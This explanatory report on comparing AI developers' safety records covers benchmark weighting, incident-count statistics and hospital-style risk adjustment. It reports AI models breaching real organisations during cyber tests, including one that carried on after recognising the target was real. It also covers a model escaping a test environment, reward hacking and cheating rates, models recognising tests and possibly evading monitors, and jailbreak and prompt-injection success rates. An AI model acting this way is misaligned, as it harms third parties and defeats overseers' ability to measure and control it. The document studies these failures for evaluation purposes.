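| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.9 | 78.2 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| o1 | 78.3 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | 98.6 | 66.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.0 | 99.9 | 60.9 | 41.5 |

OpenAI's o1 ranks first with equal weights, but Claude overtakes it once safety has more than about 69% of the weight. Both weightings are defensible, so their order isn't very meaningful. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 stay well behind under either weighting, which is a much more reliable result.

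The simple formula would also reward a model that refused every request. Such a model would score 100 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and with 75% of the weight on safety its total would be 75, far ahead of Gemini. Multiplying the two scores would avoid this, because a useless model would then get zero. A publisher could instead set a minimum score for helpfulness and rank only the models that reach it.

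How much weight an index should give refusal depends on who is asking and how much harm a mistake could do. A heavy weight makes sense for chemical weapons, because one harmful answer could contribute to many deaths. It is harder to justify for cybersecurity. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and it counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. An index that uses the same weight for both subjects will probably give refusal too little weight for chemical weapons or too much for cybersecurity.

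### Testing the service or the bare model

Artificial Analysis tries to simulate what a motivated person could get from each model. It tests closed models through their developers' services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, which are separate systems that screen requests or responses.

For that purpose the difference in treatment is fair, because someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers off and a customer of a closed service cannot. The test may even score open-weight models too favorably, since anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to refuse less.

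Using the same scores to judge how well developers train their models to refuse would be unfair, because a closed model may have a filter helping it. The scores are also a poor guide for a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters. Filters can matter a lot. For example, Mistral Large got a higher AILuminate grade with guardrails than without them. Publishing two scores for each open-weight model, one with a standard set of classifiers and one without, would address both problems.

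The gap between open and closed models can be wide, but it varies with the behaviour tested. Oathout and colleagues found that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, while every closed model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported Gray Swan's results under a headline describing open models as "faring worst". That fits the prompt injection results, where Nvidia's Nemotron and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had rates of 94.3% and 64.7%. But on reward hacking, the worst rates that Fakti.bg lists belong to two closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%).

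Among closed models, which developer can truthfully claim the best result also depends on the test. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a study of 15 closed models by the networking company Cisco, which compared attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% for single messages to 73% for conversations. Anthropic's models did best on single messages, with rates in the low single digits, but their rates reached 11 to 16% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high rate on single messages but the lowest of all in conversations, about 8%.

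Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate in conversations, 88%, with its reasoning mode off. Turning the mode on cut the rate roughly in half. A ranking that lists only "Grok 4.1 Fast" would leave out this difference, so customers wouldn't learn that they can lower the rate by changing the setting.

Tests with the same name may differ. HarmBench originally used 16 attack methods and its own classifier to judge the replies. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the version in Stanford's HELM Safety ranking makes each harmful request directly and uses a different classifier. Direct requests are usually easier for a model to refuse, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

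### One developer, several results

Google could rank near the top or the bottom in December 2026, depending on the model and the test. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest reported rate on prompt injection, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest on reward hacking. Because the tests differ as well as the models, this contrast alone doesn't show that Google's models differ from one another.

Results from a single test can differ widely between models from the same developer. On reward hacking, Gray Swan gives 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average of the three is 29.8%, which describes none of them well. An average weighted by use would describe what Google's customers encounter, but it would require usage figures for each model. It would also change whenever customers switched models, even if Google changed nothing.

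Naming the exact model also explains why reports have given different reward hacking rates for OpenAI. Gray Swan's page lists 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The difference is far smaller than the gap between OpenAI and Google, but neither number is a score for OpenAI as a whole.

A second test of cheating gives a further reason for caution, because its scores are clearly not on the same scale as Gray Swan's. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes the test, CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39%, while Gemini reached 75% and Grok 78%.

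In both tests, Claude cheated relatively little, while Grok and at least some Gemini models cheated a lot. The results for OpenAI may conflict. Any OpenAI model in CheatBench must have had a rate of at least 39%, since Muse Spark came second, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Gray Swan's test. Astra's report is dated November, so OpenAI may have improved its models in between. The tests may also tempt models in different ways. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating, so the wording of a task could account for part of the difference.

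### Safety scores and general ability

A model can also score well on a safety test simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues built a general capability score from ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that results on many safety tests followed it closely. The title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

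The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. If a safety test had a correlation of 0.9 with capability, capability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores, and the safety ranking would mostly repeat the capability ranking. The test would still have some value, because a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is safer whatever the reason, but it would be a bad way to find out which developers put more effort into safety.

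More recent results suggest that the relationship between capability and safety varies a lot between tests. In Cisco's study, giving Grok 4.1 Fast more scope to reason made it harder to attack. Reward hacking, however, may increase as models get better at reasoning. IT Brew explains that much recent progress in reasoning comes from training that rewards models for results a computer can check, which can also teach them to exploit loopholes. Artificial Analysis charts its safety scores against its own measure of intelligence, which at least lets readers compare models of similar ability.

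A model's ability also affects how much a failure matters. A weak model that agrees to help with a cyberattack may produce code that doesn't work, while a strong one may produce something dangerous. A simple violation rate counts each as one violation. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the request separately from the response and having cyber experts judge whether what the model built is dangerous. This is slower and more expensive than counting refusals, but it comes much closer to measuring harm.

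### How tests age

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced a standard set of safety tests and observed that developers reported capability results in a fairly standard way but safety results much less so. Two of its tests now separate models much less well, and the Stanford AIMS Lab marks both as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched together near the limit. They are HarmBench and *XSTest*, which tests whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. This version of HarmBench has 400 items, so a lead of one percentage point comes from only four responses.

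Scale AI retired its Adversarial Robustness ranking in January 2025. Its successor, FORTRESS, has more than 1,000 prompts, of which 500 are public. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. Private items should stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't check whether the prompts are sensible or whether the grader marked the responses correctly.

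Gray Swan also collects new attacks through public contests with prizes. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The AI centre at NIST, the US standards agency, worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers on a research paper about an earlier contest. Contests keep the attacks up to date, but success rates are hard to compare from one contest to the next because both the attackers and the attacks change.

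The models change even faster. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026. By early December, Gray Swan had results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Sol, Grok 4.7 and several versions of Gemini 4. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing power while models' abilities become harder to measure.

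### Models that recognise a test

All of these rankings assume that a model behaves in tests roughly as it would in use, which is doubtful if the model can tell it is being tested. The newest evidence is in Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. By Mowshowitz's reading, Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier models were, but the evidence on how far this changes its behaviour is mixed. He quotes one case in which Argon decided against a hack because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That was the right decision, but the reason might not apply if Argon thought nobody was watching.

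The possible size of the error depends on how often a model recognises the test. Suppose that it recognises a share a of the test runs, never misbehaves in those, and behaves normally in the rest. Then:

rate in ordinary use = measured rate ÷ (1 − a)

If models never misbehaved when they recognised a test, a model with a measured misbehaviour rate of 2% that recognised 80% of its test runs would have a true rate of 10%. Another with a measured rate of 4% that recognised 20% would have a true rate of 5%, so the ranking would put the two in the wrong order. The numbers are invented and the case is a bad one, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. To correct a ranking in this way, a publisher would need an estimate of how often each model recognises tests, and also evidence of how each one behaves when it does not suspect a test.

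Test recognition is probably a bigger problem for some rankings than for others. A model that spots a suspicious instruction in an email and ignores it has behaved as a prompt injection test intends, even if it suspected a test. A filter outside the model works the same way whatever the model suspects. Test recognition is more worrying in rankings of reward hacking, which are meant to show whether a model will cheat when it expects to get away with it. Mazeika told IT Brew that models know they are being monitored and can learn in training that evading the monitors is the most efficient way to earn their reward. A low rate of cheating could therefore mean either that a model is honest or that it is good at noticing when someone is checking.

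## Counting incidents: exposure, detection and chance

Incident records cover harm that has already happened, so they are less distorted than test results if a model behaves differently when it appears to be observed. But an incident enters the public record only if people notice and disclose it. Serious incidents are also rare enough that luck strongly influences which developers have had one.

### What a published count is made of

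The number of incidents the public hears about is the product of four quantities:

published incidents = true rate × exposure × share detected × share disclosed

Exposure is the amount of use, which an analyst might count in conversations, test runs or hours of autonomous work. The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of use. Only the true rate reflects how safe a system is, and it also depends partly on what people use the system for.

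Suppose two developers' systems get equal use. Developer A has 40 incidents, detects 20% of them and discloses half of those it detects, so the public hears of 4. Developer B has 10 incidents, detects 80% and discloses all of them, so the public hears of 8. B looks twice as dangerous as A, although A has four times as many incidents.

If A then improved its monitoring until it also detected 80%, its published count would rise from 4 to 16 with no change in how its systems behave. This is a realistic concern because developers are adding monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a long-running model, the company saw failures that its pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions before restoring limited access. The added monitoring should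 make the model safer, but it should also help OpenAI notice more of the failures that remain.

Dividing the count by the two shares would give the true number, if both shares were known. The share detected is harder to find because nobody has a list of the missed incidents. Ecologists solve a similar problem when counting animals by comparing two independent searches. Suppose a developer's review finds 12 incidents, its testing contractor's review finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The developer found 6 of the contractor's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all incidents and that the true total is about 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to catch the same conspicuous cases, which seems likely.

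### How the breaches of 2026 came to light

Between July and September 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were meant to break into simulated networks and to have no internet access.

| Developer | Organisations breached | Who noticed | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, in July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own |
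| Anthropic | Three, the earliest in April | Anthropic, in a review that began on 23 July | Anthropic published a report on 30 July |
| Meta | One | Irregular, a company that runs such tests for developers | Meta confirmed it on 5 August, the day The Information reported it |
| Google | Three, in May | Irregular, which told Google in late July | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal |

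According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI did not recognise its own attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI later had two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analyse the event. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their analysis is not evidence about other weeks.

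Anthropic looked because OpenAI had found something. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff identified all three incidents within two days of starting the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. So the number of breaches known at Anthropic went from zero to three in two days, about three months after the earliest one, and nothing about the models' past behaviour had changed. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." (Its search may not have found everything. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) notes that Anthropic has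 since reported a fourth.)

Google is the clearest case of a developer's incident count depending on the share it discloses. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google made sure the three companies knew, but decided not to tell the public because its model had done the companies no damage. For about seven weeks, Google and Anthropic each knew that their models had breached three organisations, but a public tally would have shown three for Anthropic and none for Google.

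The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta issued its statement later on the day The Information published its story, so it is hard to say whether Meta would have disclosed the breach without that story.

### Incidents at the best-graded companies

The Future of Life Institute ranked the same four companies highest in July 2026. A reader might conclude that its ranking is backwards, or at least that its grades are worthless.

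The breaches are evidence against these companies' practices. Anthropic accepts that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A reviewer could reasonably mark the company down for that. The institute's reviewers couldn't have done so in July, because their evidence ended on 3 June. Some of the breaches had happened by then, but nobody had reported them.

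To justify reversing the ranking, though, a reader would have to know how the lower-ranked companies would have done under the same tests and scrutiny. Known breaches would probably cluster near the top even if the companies there were no more careless than the rest. A company that runs many cybersecurity tests has more chances for one to go wrong. Its models also have to be good enough at hacking to get into a real system, so a weak model could have the same access and breach nothing. A breach then becomes known only if someone finds it in the transcripts and someone publishes it. The institute gave its best grades partly for openness, so the companies it ranked highest are also more likely to make their incidents public.

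The known breaches don't show that the top four are safer, either. They could also fit a world in which every developer's testing is equally prone to breaches, or one in which the leading companies take more risks because they are racing one another.

One case from outside the institute's index shows why a developer's lack of incident reports is weak evidence that no incidents occurred. Frontier Security, an American research firm, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got out of a test environment built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* adds that, unlike the American models, Kimi did not try to breach other companies' websites. Outsiders could run the test because Moonshot lets anyone download the model. For the same reason, Moonshot has no logs of what Kimi does on other people's machines,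 so it must detect almost none of the incidents that happen there.

A better comparison comes from one tester observing several models under the same conditions. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study of seven models that recorded 19 actions clearly beyond the limits of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. If these two models had the same number of runs and the same true rate of such actions, and the actions were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. The actions may not be independent, since one run can produce several. Still, the study gives a much stronger reason to worry about Mythos 5 than the tally of disclosed breaches does. The result applies to the model as tested, with open internet access and some safety filters off,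 and not to the product that customers use.

### Deciding what to count

Anthropic's report is unusually useful because it includes an exposure figure. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, or 2.1 per 100,000 runs. But the count depends on the unit. One incident comprised four separate runs that breached the same organisation, so counting runs gives six, or 4.3 per 100,000. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, so counting affected systems would give more than 15.

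The rate also depends on which measure of exposure is used. If the connection was open by mistake in only a tenth of the runs reviewed, the rate in those runs was ten times higher. Runs also differ in length, and a model that works for a day has more opportunities to do damage than one that stops after ten minutes. To compare Anthropic with the other three companies, an analyst would need figures from all four that use the same definitions.

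A plain count also treats incidents of very different severity as equal. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google says that Gemini stopped in each case once it realised the company was real. Among Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but carried on, while a newer internal model stopped after reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, so they are only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

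### How much luck can explain

Even with equal exposure and perfect reporting, small counts are a poor guide to underlying rates. Suppose that one developer has three incidents in a year and another has one. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution:

chance of exactly k incidents = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

where m is the expected number, meaning the average over many years of the same kind. A developer with an expected number of 1 has a 37% chance of no incidents, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. It could look perfect one year and alarming the next without having changed anything.

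An observed count of incidents can be used to estimate a range for the expected number. For a developer with three incidents, the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 8.8. If the expected number were below 0.6, three or more incidents would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above 8.8, three or fewer would be just as unlikely. For a developer with one incident, the interval is 0.03 to 5.6. The two intervals mostly overlap, so the counts are very weak evidence of which developer is safer.

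Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, but a direct test gives the same answer here. If both developers had the same true rate, each of the four incidents would be equally likely to happen to either. One developer or the other would have at least three of the four in 10 of the 16 possible sequences, or 62.5% of the time. If every incident happened to the same developer, most statisticians would call the result surprising only if there were at least six. An analyst would need roughly 70 incidents between the two developers to have an 80% chance of detecting that one's rate was double the other's.

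Many of the 2026 breaches had a common cause, so they provide less information than the same number of independent breaches would. Eight of them happened when tests involving Irregular had internet access by mistake: three at Anthropic, three at Google, one at Meta and one at OpenAI, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that OpenAI disclosed its breach on 4 August and that the model had attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. A shared name also led to one of Anthropic's breaches and one of Google's. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, cite an unnamed source who said that OpenAI's breach occurred in the same evaluation as Anthropic's. The Poisson calculation assumes independent incidents, but these eight are closer to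 one mistake with eight consequences, and a developer could have avoided its share of them by using another contractor.

### What a clean record is worth

A developer with no known incidents may still have an incident rate above zero. If the true chance of an incident in each run is p, the chance of getting through n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3 ÷ n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n runs with no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in n, at 95% confidence.

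A rival that had completed 141,006 runs without a breach could therefore have a true rate as high as 3 in 141,006, the rate Anthropic observed. If the rival had completed only 10,000 runs, the upper limit would be 3 in 10,000, about 14 times as high. A developer that completes fewer runs is also more likely to record no breaches, even if its true rate is the same.

The rule also assumes that the developer would have noticed any incident. If the developer detects only one incident in five, the limit is five times higher. If a company has never reviewed its transcripts, a count of zero can't be used to set a limit.

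### Injury rates and self-driving cars

The construction industry has faced this problem on a large scale. American employers must record injuries that need more than first aid. The injury rate is the number of these injuries per 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to assess managers.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) calculated how precise this measure could be. They also fitted statistical models to monthly records from ten construction companies to see whether past rates predicted future ones.

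Hallowell and colleagues give an invented example of a medium-sized company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours and a large one with 24 in 6 million hours. The medium-sized company's rate is 1.4 injuries per 200,000 hours (95% interval 0.69 to 2.95), and the large company's is 0.8 (0.54 to 1.19). They call the two records statistically indistinguishable. A direct test broadly supports them, because if the true rates were equal, the medium-sized company would have 7 or more of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time. The large company is still probably the safer choice, but this record doesn't justify paying much extra for it.

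To report an injury rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, over which it would have had about 1,500 injuries. A developer with three or four incidents has far too few for a decimal place in its rate to be meaningful.

In the real records, Hallowell and colleagues' best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4% of trials, so they concluded that changes in the rate were 96 to 98% random. This conclusion probably overstates the role of chance, since a model can also fail because it lacks the right information. They needed at least 100 months of data for reasonable predictions. An AI developer will have replaced its models many times in eight years, so an incident record that long would mostly describe systems that nobody uses any more.

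They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths, although they could have missed a weak one because deaths are so rare. Injuries and deaths seem to have different causes, which undermines the old assumption that preventing small accidents also prevents large ones in a fixed proportion. If AI resembles construction in this respect, a low rate of minor failures is only weak evidence that catastrophic ones are unlikely.

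The study's reported total of 3.26 trillion hours of work cannot be right, because over 15 years it would mean more than 100 million full-time workers at ten companies. Its funders also belong to an industry alliance, and construction and energy companies have an interest in showing that a measure clients use to judge them is unreliable. Neither problem affects the calculations about precision, which follow from the size of the counts.

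Self-driving cars show that even a good measure of exposure isn't enough. For years, California required companies that tested these cars on public roads to report both the miles they drove and their disengagements, when the system hands over control or the safety driver takes it, so readers could calculate a rate per mile. But a disengagement is often a precaution, and a company that tells its drivers to step in early will report more of them than one whose drivers wait longer. Hospital error reports have a similar problem, because a ward where staff feel safe admitting mistakes may file more reports than a dangerous ward where they don't.

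### What incident databases add

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor gather incidents that somebody has already reported. They save researchers a lot of searching, but they can't correct for what developers fail to detect or choose not to disclose. Google's breaches happened in May, and a news-based collection could not have included them until September.

News coverage adds another bias, since journalists will write more about a breach by a famous American company than about the same breach by an obscure one. People who maintain incident collections also have to decide which reports belong together. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers breaches of three organisations in a single monitor entry, so an analyst who counted entries would get one incident where Anthropic counted three. The entry is a convenient starting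 point because it has an AI-generated summary and explains why the event was classed as an incident, but anyone comparing developers should go back to the original reports.

### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting could raise the share of incidents disclosed, at least to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the deadlines as 15 days, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent. The public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk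 from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act also provide for reports of serious incidents to the authorities.

California's reporting duty covers only some of the incidents that would interest a buyer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the act sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Breaches like those of 2026, which seem to have done limited harm, may often fall outside the duty.

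The public will also see very little of what developers report. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's Public Records Act and requires the office to publish only anonymised and aggregated information every year from 1 January 2027. CalMatters (2025) noted that the anonymity will prevent readers from seeing which models pose a threat. Buyers also can't learn anything about a single developer from an industry-wide total. Some secrecy is still reasonable, because a detailed report could help an attacker and a company may be franker with an official than with its competitors.

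Even the industry-wide total will need careful reading. If the second yearly report lists more incidents than the first, AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it more, or developers may have got better at finding and reporting incidents.

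## Adjusting for differences in what each developer's systems are used for

Even if every developer found and disclosed all its incidents, a developer's incident rate would still depend on what people use its systems for. An agent that runs commands on a company's servers can do more damage than a chatbot that suggests recipes. A developer's mix of users, tasks and settings is called its case mix, and risk adjustment is the statistical correction for differences in case mix. Both ideas come from medicine, where officials started publishing hospital death rates before there was an agreed way to compare them.

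### Two early sets of death rates

In 1986, the US agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began publishing yearly death rates for individual hospitals. The first report covered 17 broad groups of diagnoses and procedures, and flagged hospitals with more deaths than expected for potential quality problems. The agency adjusted for differences between patients, but only using information from insurance claims. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (Normand and Shahian, 2007) reports that critics attacked the figures for taking too little account of how ill the patients were. For example, the agency had attributed a high death rate to a hospice. It suspended publication in 1994.

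New York State concentrated on heart surgery and collected clinical data for the purpose. Among 7,596 patients who had open heart surgery there in the first half of 1989, crude death rates (deaths divided by patients) ranged from 2.2% to 14.3% between hospitals. The hospital with the highest rate might have had poor surgeons or accepted patients whom others turned away. According to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*, the state gave the New York Times adjusted results in 1990 with hospitals identified only by number, and their names became public the next day. Figures for individual surgeons came out later, after a lawsuit.

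How sick a hospital's patients are can change how it compares with others. In Massachusetts data from 2002, two hospitals each had 15 deaths among bypass patients, with crude death rates of 3.9% and 3.6%. The first had sicker patients, so its expected death rate was 2.9%, compared with 1.9% at the second. The first had about 1.3 times as many deaths as expected, and the second about 1.9 times as many.

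### Observed harms divided by expected harms

An invented example with two AI developers shows where an expected rate comes from.

| | Chat sessions | Harms per million | Agent sessions | Harms per million | Crude rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20 million | 1 | 80 million | 10 | 8.2 |
| Developer B | 80 million | 1.5 | 20 million | 15 | 4.2 |

A is safer than B in both chat and agent sessions, but its crude rate is almost twice as high because most of its use is of the riskier kind. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

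The usual correction is indirect standardisation. An analyst first pools the two developers to get an average rate for each type of session. Together they have 140 harms in 100 million chat sessions, or 1.4 per million, and 1,100 harms in 100 million agent sessions, or 11 per million. The analyst then works out how many harms each developer would have had at those average rates:

expected harms for A = (20 × 1.4) + (80 × 11) = 908

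expected harms for B = (80 × 1.4) + (20 × 11) = 332

A had 820 harms and B had 420, so the ratio of observed to expected harms is about 0.90 for A and 1.27 for B. A had about 10% fewer harms than average for the work its systems do, and B had about 27% more. To turn the ratios into rates, the analyst multiplies each by the overall rate of 6.2 per million, which gives 5.6 for A and 7.8 for B.

New York's method has the same structure, but patients differ in too many ways to sort into two groups. The state's analysts used logistic regression, which estimates each patient's chance of dying, p, from a list of risk factors:

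log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...

Each x is a risk factor, such as kidney failure, and each b is the weight that best fits the combined records of all the hospitals. The sum of p over a hospital's patients is its expected number of deaths. The analysts then divide observed deaths by expected deaths and multiply the result by the statewide death rate.

The weights can be large. In the Massachusetts model, cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, multiplied the odds of death by about 3.2. A heart attack in the previous six hours multiplied them by about 9.9. A patient who would otherwise have a 1% chance of dying would have a 3% chance with shock alone and a 24% chance with both.

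Indirect standardisation can distort rankings because it compares each developer with the average for its own mix of work, and the mixes differ. B's harm rates are 1.5 times A's for both types of session, but its ratio is only 1.4 times A's. Two equally safe developers can also get different ratios. If both have twice the average harm rate in chat and the average rate in agent sessions, one that does 90% chat has a ratio of about 1.5, while one that does 90% agent work has a ratio of about 1.0.

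Direct standardisation avoids this by applying each developer's own rates to one common mix of uses. With half chat and half agent sessions, A would have 5.5 harms per million and B 8.25, which correctly puts B's rate at 1.5 times A's. But the method needs a dependable rate for every type of use at every developer, and a developer whose systems are rarely used for one type won't have a dependable rate for it.

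### Risks that nobody recorded, or that somebody exaggerated

An analyst can adjust only for risks that appear in the records. Normand and Shahian describe comparisons of New York's clinical database with insurance data, in which the clinical data explained differences in deaths better. The insurance-based models improved considerably once researchers added a few clinical facts, such as whether the patient had previously had heart surgery. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since a few well-chosen facts about each session might be enough. But a record labelled only "coding" could describe work on a student's website or on a hospital's live database.

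Institutions can also record data differently. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) gives an invented example of two hospitals that each treat 7,000 identical patients and have 1,500 deaths. One records every patient's additional illnesses correctly and the other misses many. The second hospital's patients therefore look healthier than they are, and the model predicts only 743 deaths there instead of 1,500. Hospital ratios are usually multiplied by 100, so the first hospital gets 100 and the second 202, although their unadjusted death rates correctly show no difference.

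Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, replied that this example is extreme and artificial, and that the important question is how much recording affects real ratios. They have a point, because leaving additional illnesses out of the English calculation altogether changes the ratio by more than five points in only 16% of hospital trusts.

Surgeons can also exaggerate their patients' risk factors to improve their results, as Normand and Shahian explain, citing a 1995 article by Green and Wintfeld. A surgeon who falsely records shock for the patient with a 1% risk triples that patient's expected risk, and the surgeon's ratio falls without any change in the care. If a state reports only bypass operations done on their own, a surgeon who expects a bad result can also keep the case out of the report by adding a trivial second procedure. Massachusetts therefore ruled that a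 bypass still counted as done on its own if the surgeon also closed a common type of small hole in the heart.

Massachusetts also checked the records thoroughly. One audit covered 500 cases, including every death. In another, three senior surgeons reviewed 724 charts and made 835 changes, each by unanimous agreement. Checking on this scale was feasible because the whole report covered only 4,603 bypass operations. Auditors of AI use would have to rely on samples, which would need to include most of the known harms.

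### The constant risk fallacy

The health researcher Jonathan Nicholl pointed out that, more generally, adjusting for a risk factor can make a comparison less fair than an unadjusted one. A standard model gives the factor the same weight everywhere, but the factor may indicate much greater danger at one hospital than at another. Researchers call the assumption of equal weight the constant risk fallacy.

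Poor recording is one cause of the fallacy, which can also arise when all the records are accurate. Emergency patients are usually seriously ill, so the model predicts a higher death rate for them. If one hospital often admits people with minor problems as emergencies, the model will predict too many deaths there and the hospital will look better than it is.

Mohammed and colleagues looked for this in four English hospitals whose published ratios ran from 88 to 143. At all four, being an emergency admission raised the odds of death by more than the national model allowed for, with the excess ranging from 38% to 355%. The share of emergency patients who went home (or died) on the day they arrived ranged from about 10% to 20%, and these patients died less than half as often as other emergency patients. The hospitals evidently differed in whom they chose to admit.

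The hospital with the best ratio also recorded the most additional illness, though its crude death rate and lengths of stay gave no sign that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals began recording more diagnoses, the differences in how strongly additional illness predicted death shrank, and by the third year they were no longer statistically significant. This fits well with the explanation that the hospitals differed in how they recorded illness, but four hospitals from one region are a small sample, and the researchers called for a national study.

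They suggest asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient had gone to a different hospital. A patient's age and sex would stay the same, but emergency status might change. Analysts can also test statistically whether a factor predicts death more strongly at some hospitals than at others. A large difference is a warning that hospitals may be recording the factor differently, but it could also come from real differences in care. No statistical method can separate these two explanations, so somebody has to investigate.

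"Agent session" would fail the first test, because each developer decides what to call an agent. Suppose B relabels 10 million of its chat sessions as agent sessions because they include a web search. When the analyst recalculates the pooled rates, B's ratio falls from 1.27 to 1.05 and A's rises from 0.90 to 0.98. Most of the gap disappears, although no session has become safer or more dangerous. B might have had good reasons for the new label. To prevent this problem, one outside body should write the definitions and apply them to a sample of every developer's sessions.

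### Do adjusted death rates measure quality?

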